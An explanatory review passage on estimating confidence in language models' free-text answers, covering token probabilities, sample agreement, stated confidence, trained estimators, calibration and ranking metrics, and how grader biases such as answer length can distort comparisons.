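# Overconfidence in language models, and whether trained uncertainty estimators beat prompting and token probabilities on open-ended answers

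## What confidence in a free-text answer means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. A person who has to act on an answer would like a confidence score, a number that is high when the answer is probably correct and low when it probably isn't. Researchers have found several ways to compute one, and they often find that the scores are too high. This field, called uncertainty quantification, is older than language models. A program that sorts photographs into ten classes can give each class a probability, but a chatbot has no such list of possible answers, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Most of the difficulty comes from not having that list.

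### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the model emits a special end token or the text reaches a preset length, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. This process doesn't look anything up unless a developer has attached a search tool. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists, explains that fluent output can be wrong because the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

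A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds an adjustment to the numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, or hidden states. They change with each question, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. The model then converts the final activations into one raw score per vocabulary token and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

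That last step discards information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks activations as more informative about uncertainty than token probabilities, and token probabilities as more informative than the meanings of finished answers. In its example, a very small model answered a mathematics question repeatedly. The answers agreed with each other and were wrong, while the activations lay close to a direction that marks uncertainty. A single example from one very small model only illustrates what people hope to gain by reading activations.

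Some confidence scores also depend on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. A score that counts agreement among greedy answers would therefore indicate complete certainty on every question. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Sampled answers to one question can differ, and how much they differ gives information about the model's confidence.

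### One question in two formats

If a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" and given four options (A for Paris, B for Rome, C for London, D for Madrid), its answer is a single letter, which is a single token. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1, then 0.9 is the probability of the next token, of the wording and of choosing Paris. That number is well calibrated if answers given a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. There is some reason to expect good calibration on multiple choice. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that ordinary training should push single-token probabilities towards the true frequencies, and that recent models had become better calibrated as they became more accurate.

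Without fixed options, the probability of a particular wording can differ from the probability of the answer it expresses. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so the model's probability of answering Paris is 0.9, although neither wording has a probability above 0.5.

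Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token. If the model starts with "It's" instead, "Paris" has a probability of 1 as the next token, because in this example nothing else ever follows "It's". Both numbers measure how likely the model is to write "Paris" next, given the text so far, rather than how likely Paris is to be the capital of France.

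The probability of a wording, or sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For "It's Paris" that is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, and fifty give about 0.005, although the fifty-token answer may be correct in every detail. Sequence probability also falls when the same answer can be worded in several ways, as is often the case in free text. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test that has an extra option synonymous with an existing one. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each looks less likely than before, though the facts have not changed.

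Adding up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning partly fixes this. "Paris" and "It's Paris" together get 0.9, the same as in the multiple-choice version. But 0.9 is the share of attempts in which this model would answer Paris, which can differ from the probability that Paris is correct. If people often get a country's capital wrong, a model trained on their writing might assign 0.9 to the wrong city.

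Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model makes an arbitrary error if, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it names the right protein variant on one attempt and a neighbouring variant on the next. Consistent errors can arise when, for example, the training text repeats a misconception. Repeated sampling detects arbitrary errors but not consistent ones. It can also wrongly suggest an error when a question has several acceptable answers that differ in meaning. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) examines such questions. An example is "Name any prime number below 208", from a test set by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022).

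In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, where that test set appears, Lin and colleagues point out that token probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, whereas users want uncertainty about the claim itself. For example, someone who thinks a vaccine will probably work has an opinion about the vaccine, not about the words used to describe it.

Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and had a strong language model judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. With the options present, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and better in more capable models. Without them, the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length, was a poor guide to correctness and did not improve comparably in more capable models. Results from multiple-choice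 tests are therefore weak evidence about free-text answers.

"Correct" needs a definition too. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, and a grader that compares strings will fail one of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a failed string match may mean only that the answer key left out a valid alternative. Whatever the grader, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a usable statement of the target in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*. Write *x* for the question, *y* for the model's answer, *y*\* for the true answer and *s*(*y*, *y*\*) for the grade, between 0 and 1. A confidence score is then a function *g* with

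*g*(*x*, *y*) ≈ E[ *s*(*y*, *y*\*) | *x*, *y* ],

which is to say the grade one should expect after seeing the question and the answer but not the key. If grades are simply right or wrong, this is the probability of being correct. The function takes the answer as an input, so two different answers to one question can get different scores. Some popular measures don't meet this description. They score the question as a whole, by how scattered the answers to it are.

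### Overconfidence, hallucination and refusal

A model is overconfident on a set of answers when its average confidence exceeds the share that are correct. If it averages 90% confidence on 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The ideal is calibration, where a fraction *p* of all answers with confidence *p* are correct. Even a calibrated model should get one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, so a single such error is no evidence of overconfidence. Average confidence can match accuracy even when the scores are too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so researchers also measure the gap within groups of similar confidence (expected calibration error, ECE) and, separately, how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC).

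Hallucination is different from overconfidence, although the two terms often appear together. Kang and colleagues use "hallucination" for content that is factually incorrect or that the supplied context does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, include confidence in the definition, describing hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. The wider definition is more useful for studying confidence scores because it lets an answer's falsity and its score vary independently.

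How certain an answer sounds and how well calibrated the model's probabilities are can vary separately. In an earlier version of that work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, and all three sounded certain. A model that gave every day of the year a probability of 1/365 and then sampled one would be wrong 364 times in 365, yet its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. The error would come from giving a date at all, and the reader would not see the low probability behind it.

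Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors arise even when the training text is error-free. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model trained only on next-token prediction should hallucinate at a rate of at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can lower the rate, but the usual tests reward guessing.

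Refusal, which technical papers call abstention, is an action rather than a confidence score. Models also refuse for policy reasons unrelated to doubt, but the refusals that matter here are those where "I don't know" replaces a doubtful answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but had slightly lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use this example to show that accuracy scores encourage guessing.

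A model can use a confidence score to decide whether to answer or abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when *p* is above 75%. With no penalty, it should always guess, and most popular tests impose none. This rule is reliable only if *p* is calibrated. If the scores rank answers perfectly but run 20 percentage points too high, the model will give answers it should have withheld.

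### Where a score can come from

An estimate of confidence in a free-text answer can come from four sources. Token probabilities, which the model computes as it writes, can be combined into a score. Agreement among samples is how often the answers share a meaning when the model is asked the same question several times. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is. A supervised estimator is a second, usually small model trained on answers graded right or wrong to predict whether a new answer is right. Some methods combine these sources, for instance by asking the model whether its answer is true and reading the probability of the token "True".

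| Source | Access needed | Model runs per answer | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | One | No |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several, often five to ten | No |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One, or a short second one | No |
| Supervised estimator | Usually activations or weights; text alone if a second, open model reads it | One, of the model itself or of the second model | Yes |

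Measuring agreement between sampled answers takes the most computation at the time of use. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a comparison of scores for automated marking, counts one call to the model for token probabilities, one for stated confidence and five for agreement. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten samples per question. The samples must then be compared, with up to 45 pairs for ten answers. Kapoor and colleagues criticize the method for this growth in comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues in effect answer this objection by arguing that a small model can do the comparing and that generating the answers takes most of the computation, which seems right for this number of samples. A supervised estimator shifts the work to before use, in collecting grades and training.

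Access can determine the choice of method before accuracy is considered. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read everything the model computes. Customers of a closed model get only what the company's interface returns, which has narrowed. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to obtain the log probability of every output token, along with up to five likely alternatives at each position. By 2026, according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI returned no log probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Google returned only those of the top 20 candidates, and Anthropic had never returned any. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page of its developer documentation, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

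Developers report that access to token probabilities varies between models and can change. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user had been getting probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off until GPT-5.2 began returning errors. Another found that the GPT-5.4 series gave the probability of the chosen token but no alternatives. A user of Google's interface wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those models returned no probabilities, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but a team building on a closed model would still be unwise to depend on token probabilities.

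A trained estimator is still possible when a closed model returns only text. Liu and colleagues feed the question and the closed model's answer into a separate open model, then train an estimator on the open model's activations.

A trained estimator is available more often than one might think, but it also requires graded answers, and researchers disagree about whether these are worth collecting. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a thousand graded examples are enough to beat the untrained scores they tried. Farquhar and colleagues found that agreement in meaning beat a classifier trained on activations, even when the classifier's training questions came from the same dataset as the test. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the estimators differed. Farquhar's team trained a simple classifier on the activations of an unmodified model, while Kapoor's team adjusted the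 model itself and found that free-text answers required it. A robustness study from August 2026 still had the question as its title, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*

Suppose we have a set of questions, a model's free-text answers to them, and a grade for each answer. We want to know whether an estimator trained on those grades gives better confidence scores on new answers than token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence, none of which need grades. We also want to know for which new answers it does so, since the new questions may look much like the graded ones or nothing like them, and an answer may be one word or several paragraphs.

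## How a confidence score is judged

Researchers judge confidence scores on calibration and on how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. A score can do perfectly on either test and badly on the other.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Score A gives every answer 0.6. Score B gives the six right answers 0.99 and the four wrong ones 0.91. Score A matches the model's accuracy but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Score B is far too high for the wrong answers, but a cutoff of 0.95 keeps all the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones.

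### Calibration and the trouble with bins

The usual formulas come from work on image classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this directly, because confidence can take any value in the range and few answers share exactly the same one. Evaluators instead sort the answers into *M* bins, usually of equal width, and compute two averages for each bin *B*ₘ: the share of its answers that are correct, acc(*B*ₘ), and their mean confidence, conf(*B*ₘ). A reliability diagram plots acc(*B*ₘ) against conf(*B*ₘ). The points lie along the diagonal if the score is calibrated and below it if the score is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few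 answers.

Expected calibration error weights each gap by the size of its bin. With *n* answers in all,

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

Score A has one occupied bin, with accuracy 0.6 and confidence 0.6, so its ECE is 0. If each distinct value of score B gets its own bin, the right answers contribute 0.6 × 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.4 × 0.91, so the ECE is 0.37. With ten equal-width bins, 0.91 and 0.99 both fall in the top bin, which has mean confidence 0.958 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.358. It is lower because score B is slightly too low on the right answers and far too high on the wrong ones, and these errors partly cancel when they share a bin.

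The difference is small here, but it can be large. If the right answers had all had confidence 0.62 and the wrong ones 0.57, three equal bins would put all ten answers in the middle bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE would be 0. Ten bins would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.456. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins. To guard against this, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its results with several versions of ECE and with two measures that need no bins.

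ECE also doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. Score B is overconfident by 0.958 − 0.6 = 0.358 overall, and ECE is always at least as large as this overall gap. But a large ECE could also come from a score that is too low everywhere. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where badly misjudging one group of answers is dangerous. For score B, with one bin per value, it is 0.91.

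The Brier score is one of the two measures that avoid bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the grade *h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)².

Lower is better. Score A gets (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and score B gets (6 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.91²)/10, or about 0.33. So score A wins, although score B is the one that picks out the errors. The reason becomes clear if we group answers that share a confidence value and split the Brier score into three parts:

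Brier = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − separation + miscalibration.

The first part is 0.24 for both scores. Separation is the weighted squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is 0 for score A and 0.24, the maximum, for score B. Miscalibration is the weighted squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is 0 for A and 0.33 for B. Score B has the worse Brier score because its miscalibration outweighs its perfect separation, but you can't tell from the Brier score alone which part made it worse.

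The other measure without bins is negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(*c*) over right answers and −log(1 − *c*) over wrong ones. It penalizes confident errors more heavily, and is 0.67 for score A and 0.97 for score B. As Guo and colleagues note, its expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so people usually minimize it when they train or adjust a score.

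### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(*c*(right) > *c*(wrong)) + ½ P(*c*(right) = *c*(wrong)).

The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Score B orders every pair correctly and gets 1. Score A ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

| | ECE, a bin per value | ECE, ten equal bins | Brier | AUROC |
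|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare scores that aren't probabilities, such as entropies or the number of tokens in an answer. Most comparisons of trained and untrained scores rely on it for that reason. It also doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong, unlike the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which some papers report beside it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, point out that a constant score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of errors. An AUPRC of 0.7 is therefore good when 10% of the answers are wrong, but no better than a constant score when 70% are.

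Among real scores, as with A and B, the one with the better ECE can have the worse AUROC. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, computed 16 scores for the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to trivia questions. Eccentricity, a score based on how far apart sampled answers lie, had the lowest ECE, 0.41, but also the worst AUROC, 0.37, which is well below guessing. The score with the best AUROC, 0.72, had an ECE of 0.57. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have meant picking a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

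In practice people often use a ranking to withhold answers. This is called selective prediction: a system discards a fraction *r* of its answers, starting with the least confident, and gives the rest. Plotting the average quality of the remaining answers against *r* gives a curve. Random discarding leaves quality flat, at 0.6 in the example. An oracle that knows the grades would discard the four wrong answers first and reach 1 after that. The prediction-rejection ratio measures how much of the oracle's gain a score achieves:

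PRR = (AUC(score) − AUC(random)) / (AUC(oracle) − AUC(random)),

where AUC is the area under each curve. Score B gets 1. Score A gets 0, if the system breaks its ties at random.

One advantage of PRR over AUROC is that it can use grades between right and wrong. Agnimo and colleagues graded long answers by combining the share of an answer's claims that were supported with the number of supported claims it contained. To compute AUROC, they had to count every answer graded below 0.5 as an error, but they could compute PRR from the grades directly.

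PRR is also more sensitive than AUROC to a confident mistake. Suppose a third score puts three of the wrong answers at the bottom, the six right ones above them and the last wrong answer at the very top. Its AUROC is 18/24 = 0.75, but its PRR is only about 0.15, because the system discards every right answer before that last wrong one. If we stop the curve after discarding half the answers, the PRR rises to about 0.71.

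Papers differ in how much of the rejection curve they use. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the first half, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of all answers is rarely practical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses the first 10% for one dataset and the first 30% for another, to reflect how common hallucinations are in each. All three choices are defensible, but a PRR of 0.5 in one paper and 0.4 in another may be no evidence that the first method is better.

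### Rescaling, and the labels it uses

Score B's numbers are easy to repair, because the ranking is already right. The standard repairs work on the logit, *z* = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Platt scaling replaces the confidence with

*q* = σ(*az* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)),

and picks *a* and *b* to minimize negative log-likelihood on a set of graded answers. With *a* = 2 and *b* = −7, for instance, 0.99 becomes 0.90 and 0.91 becomes 0.09. Score B's ECE drops from 0.37 to about 0.09, and its Brier score from 0.33 to about 0.01.

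Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single fitted number *T*, which softens the probabilities if *T* is above 1 and sharpens them if *T* is below 1. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Across their image datasets, it beat methods with many more parameters.

For a yes-or-no confidence, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* = 0. Dividing a positive logit by *T* leaves it positive, so no confidence can cross 0.5, and a score that is above 0.5 on nearly every answer needs *b* as well. The best *T* for the ten answers is about 3.6, which turns 0.99 into 0.78 and 0.91 into 0.65. The Brier score improves to 0.20, but the ECE with one bin per value gets slightly worse, at 0.39, because the wrong answers still get confidences above 0.5 and the right ones now get confidences that are too low.

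Applying any strictly increasing function to a score leaves AUROC and PRR unchanged, because every pair of answers stays in the same order. Recalibration can still change the order in three cases. If the fitted *a* is negative, Platt scaling reverses the ranking, and an AUROC of 0.37 becomes 0.63. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, can merge neighbouring scores into ties. Temperature scaling of a probability over more than two options can reorder questions, because the new top probability depends on all the options' logits.

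Rescaling needs labels, though. Every method that Guo and colleagues compare requires held-out examples with known answers, which they assume come from the same distribution as the test examples. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 graded answers to fit a temperature. An "unsupervised" score with a good ECE after rescaling has therefore become a supervised estimator with one or two parameters. A fair comparison of calibration would let every score use the same graded answers, or let none use any.

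Someone with graded answers can rescale an existing score with far less work than it takes to train an estimator on activations. If the trained estimator improves only ECE, rescaling may have been enough. Better AUROC or PRR is stronger evidence for training, because an increasing rescaling can't improve either one.

### Who decides which answers are right

All these formulas use a grade for the answer. People are the most trusted graders of free-text answers, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore compare the model's answer with a reference answer automatically, in one of three main ways.

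The oldest way to grade an answer is by its word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most work on uncertainty uses F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and counts an answer as correct if F1 is above a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5.

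*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of answers that F1 scores wrongly. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reference was "1813". Only one of the reply's twelve words matches, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and it fails at a threshold of 0.3. Asked how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model replied "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. For a question about what a topographic map shows, "Elevation" gets 0 against the reference "Relief", although either is a fair answer.

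The first failure follows from the formula. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it once, F1 is 2/(*n* + 1). A right answer therefore passes a cut-off of 0.3 only if it has five words or fewer, and a cut-off of 0.5 only if it has three or fewer. Chat models often write a full sentence, so this grader marks many of their right answers wrong for being too long.

AlignScore uses a small language model, trained on tasks such as fact verification and paraphrase detection, to estimate how well one text supports another. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which suits PRR. A model acting as judge is usually much larger. It reads the question, the reference and the answer, and labels the answer right or wrong.

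| Grader | Basis of the grade | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | Shared words in the same order, adjusted for both lengths | Fails long right answers; depends on the cut-off |
| ROUGE-L recall | Share of the reference found in the answer | Passes answers that list several candidates |
| AlignScore | A small trained model's estimate of support | Agrees imperfectly with people |
| Model as judge | A large model's reading of question, reference and answer | Varies with the model, the prompt and the sample |

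In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven automatic graders with human graders. They drew 450 questions at random from three datasets, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each in a brief sentence, and collected four human grades per answer. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human grades, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required the whole reference to appear. ROUGE-L F1 and graders that compare text embeddings did much worse at the usual cut-offs, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

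Janiak and colleagues also checked graders against people and found a larger gap. On 200 answers from Mistral-7B, agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. But they picked answers to highlight cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the 0.14 understates how well ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. They describe the set as made up of such disagreements, but it must also include some agreements, because both graders caught 95.7% of the errors that people found. The random sample of Santilli and colleagues is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

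Even with a perfect grader, an evaluation has to decide how to count refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination. With examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 692 of 3,610 questions taken from Google searches, so much of a confidence score's AUROC on those questions could come from recognizing refusals. Agnimo and colleagues drop refusals from their short-answer test. The same confidence score can get quite different results under these two policies.

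### How a shared bias produces a false win

Grading errors needn't ruin a comparison. Santilli and colleagues prove that random ones leave the ranking of methods intact. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence score, given whether the answer is truly right, their result simplifies to

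measured AUROC − 0.5 = (*a* + *b* − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better method still ranks first if there are enough answers and *a* + *b* is above 1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for grades flipped at random.

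Grading errors can put confidence scores in the wrong order when the errors depend on something that also affects the scores. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, with half of each group long and half short. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a score that prefers short answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long right answer wrong, it passes 30 answers, all short, and fails 70, of which 50 are long. The length score ranks the passed answers above those 50 and ties them with the other 20. Counting ties as half, its measured AUROC is 60/70, or 0.86. An ideal score, which gives 1 to every answer that is truly right and 0 to every other, ties the passed answers with the 30 right answers that the grader failed. Its measured AUROC is 55/70, or 0.79, which is lower than the length score's.

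In real comparisons, answer length can bias both the confidence score and the grader. Sequence probability penalizes long answers, and scores built from it can do the same. ROUGE-L F1 also favours short answers. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, and found that changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length on its own was competitive under word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the language-model judge and AlignScore. They suggest that this shared length bias explains why some earlier work rated sequence probability so highly.

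Janiak and colleagues tested six existing untrained detectors on three question sets to measure how their performance changes when GPT-4o-mini replaces ROUGE-L as the judge of answers. For answers that Mistral-7B wrote without examples in its prompt, average AUROC changed as follows.

| Score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore (spread of activations over samples) | 0.817 | 0.656 |
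| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Counting tokens beat every detector when answers were graded with ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy came first when the judge graded them. Another test involved repeating sentences in the model's outputs, which adds no information. On the Google questions, one repetition raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

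Their headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity on the Google questions, where its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a fall of 31% from the starting value; 45.9% comes from dividing by the lower number. Their conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods also doesn't hold for Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, the AUROC of perplexity rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725, and that of semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, while that of EigenScore fell from 0.763 to 0.686.

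The difference between the models is consistent with the explanation based on answer length. On the Google questions, ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's answers right, while the judge marked 39.0% right. For Llama, the figures were 24.2% and 43.2%. Janiak and colleagues had asked for answers "as briefly as possible" but report that the models often did not do so. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made answers look more like the references, and most of the gaps between graders shrank.

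However, length is partly a real sign of error, since wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer even by the judge's grades. With examples in the prompt, the variation in length among ten sampled answers from Llama had an AUROC of 0.751 under the judge, close to semantic entropy's 0.773. So a sensible comparison uses a grader that doesn't depend on length and still reports length as a baseline, as Agnimo and colleagues do. The baseline shows whether an elaborate score beats a token count by enough to justify the added complexity.

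Trained estimators are especially prone to this kind of false win because they learn from the labels. Training on ROUGE-L grades pushes an estimator to learn answer length, which then raises its score on a test graded by ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues re-graded only untrained detectors, so their results don't measure how large this effect is. Santilli and colleagues included probes trained on grades from the judge or from ROUGE-L recall, and list them among the methods whose ranking changed most with the test grader.

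The choice of grader doesn't always make a large difference. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) scored the same probe on short answers with four graders. On questions like those in its training data, the probe's PRR was 0.63 with AlignScore, 0.68 with a judge, and 0.70 with both ROUGE-L and exact matching. The choice of label matters more when the questions differ from the training data.

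Even with a flawless grader, a test set can contain clues in its text that reveal the labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a naive detector that uses only text similarity and no information from inside the model. It scored nearly perfectly on widely used hallucination benchmarks because of how people had constructed the examples. When they controlled for such clues, across 22 methods and 12 open models, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on activations. One is their own method, but the other, SAPLMA, dates from 2023 and had no such advantage.

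### Choosing a judge

A judge is the best automatic grader in these studies, but it can also share a bias with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model to grade answers and to compute their confidence, since a misconception in that model would affect both. They also suggest that a judge and a model's stated confidence might both respond to style or vocabulary, which would be harder to spot than a shared response to length. They recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

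Judges also disagree with one another, and a single judge can grade the same answer differently on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with one judge, the standard deviation of a method's average AUROC could reach about 0.04, which is at least as large as many published differences between methods. Using four varied judges roughly halved the standard deviation. They compute AUROC for each judge and then average the results, rather than averaging the grades first.

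They also showed how much someone promoting a method can improve its ranking by choosing the grader. For each of 14 scores, they counted how often it ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests, first using an average over judges and then using the grader that favored it most. All but one of the scores ranked in the top three more often with their most favorable grader. The probability of the least likely token rose from 12.5% of cases to 50%, and answer length rose from 31% to 56%.

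Some tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the answer exactly, as with code that must pass tests or many mathematics problems. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend including them in evaluations. For ordinary questions with free-text answers, a reported win for a trained or untrained score is only as credible as the grades used to measure it.

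## Asking the model how sure it is, and how overconfident the replies are

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, and researchers do this in two main ways.

### A written number and P(True)

One method is to have the model state its confidence as a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told models to give their best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. They also tried asking for the number in a second message, asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and offering a list of phrases such as "Almost certain" and "Likely". They converted the phrases to numbers using a survey in which 123 people had said what probability each phrase conveyed.

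The other method, P(True), comes from Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probabilities of the two options instead of waiting for a reply. With *x* for the question and *y* for the answer, the score is

P(True) = *p*(True | *x*, *y*).

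If the model also puts probability on other tokens, one can divide the probability of True by the combined probability of True and False. With 0.6 on True and 0.2 on False, that gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

P(True) avoids the main weakness of sequence probability because the verdict is a short label, however long the answer is. Judging a free-text answer becomes a two-option multiple-choice question. But P(True) needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't return. Tian and colleagues approximated it by asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it chose True.

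Any chat model can write a confidence score, but the score is coarser. Models favour round numbers, so many answers get the same score and can't be ranked against each other. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and wrote 100% confidence for every one. Its ECE was only 0.064, but the scores couldn't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

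### Why the first studies disagreed

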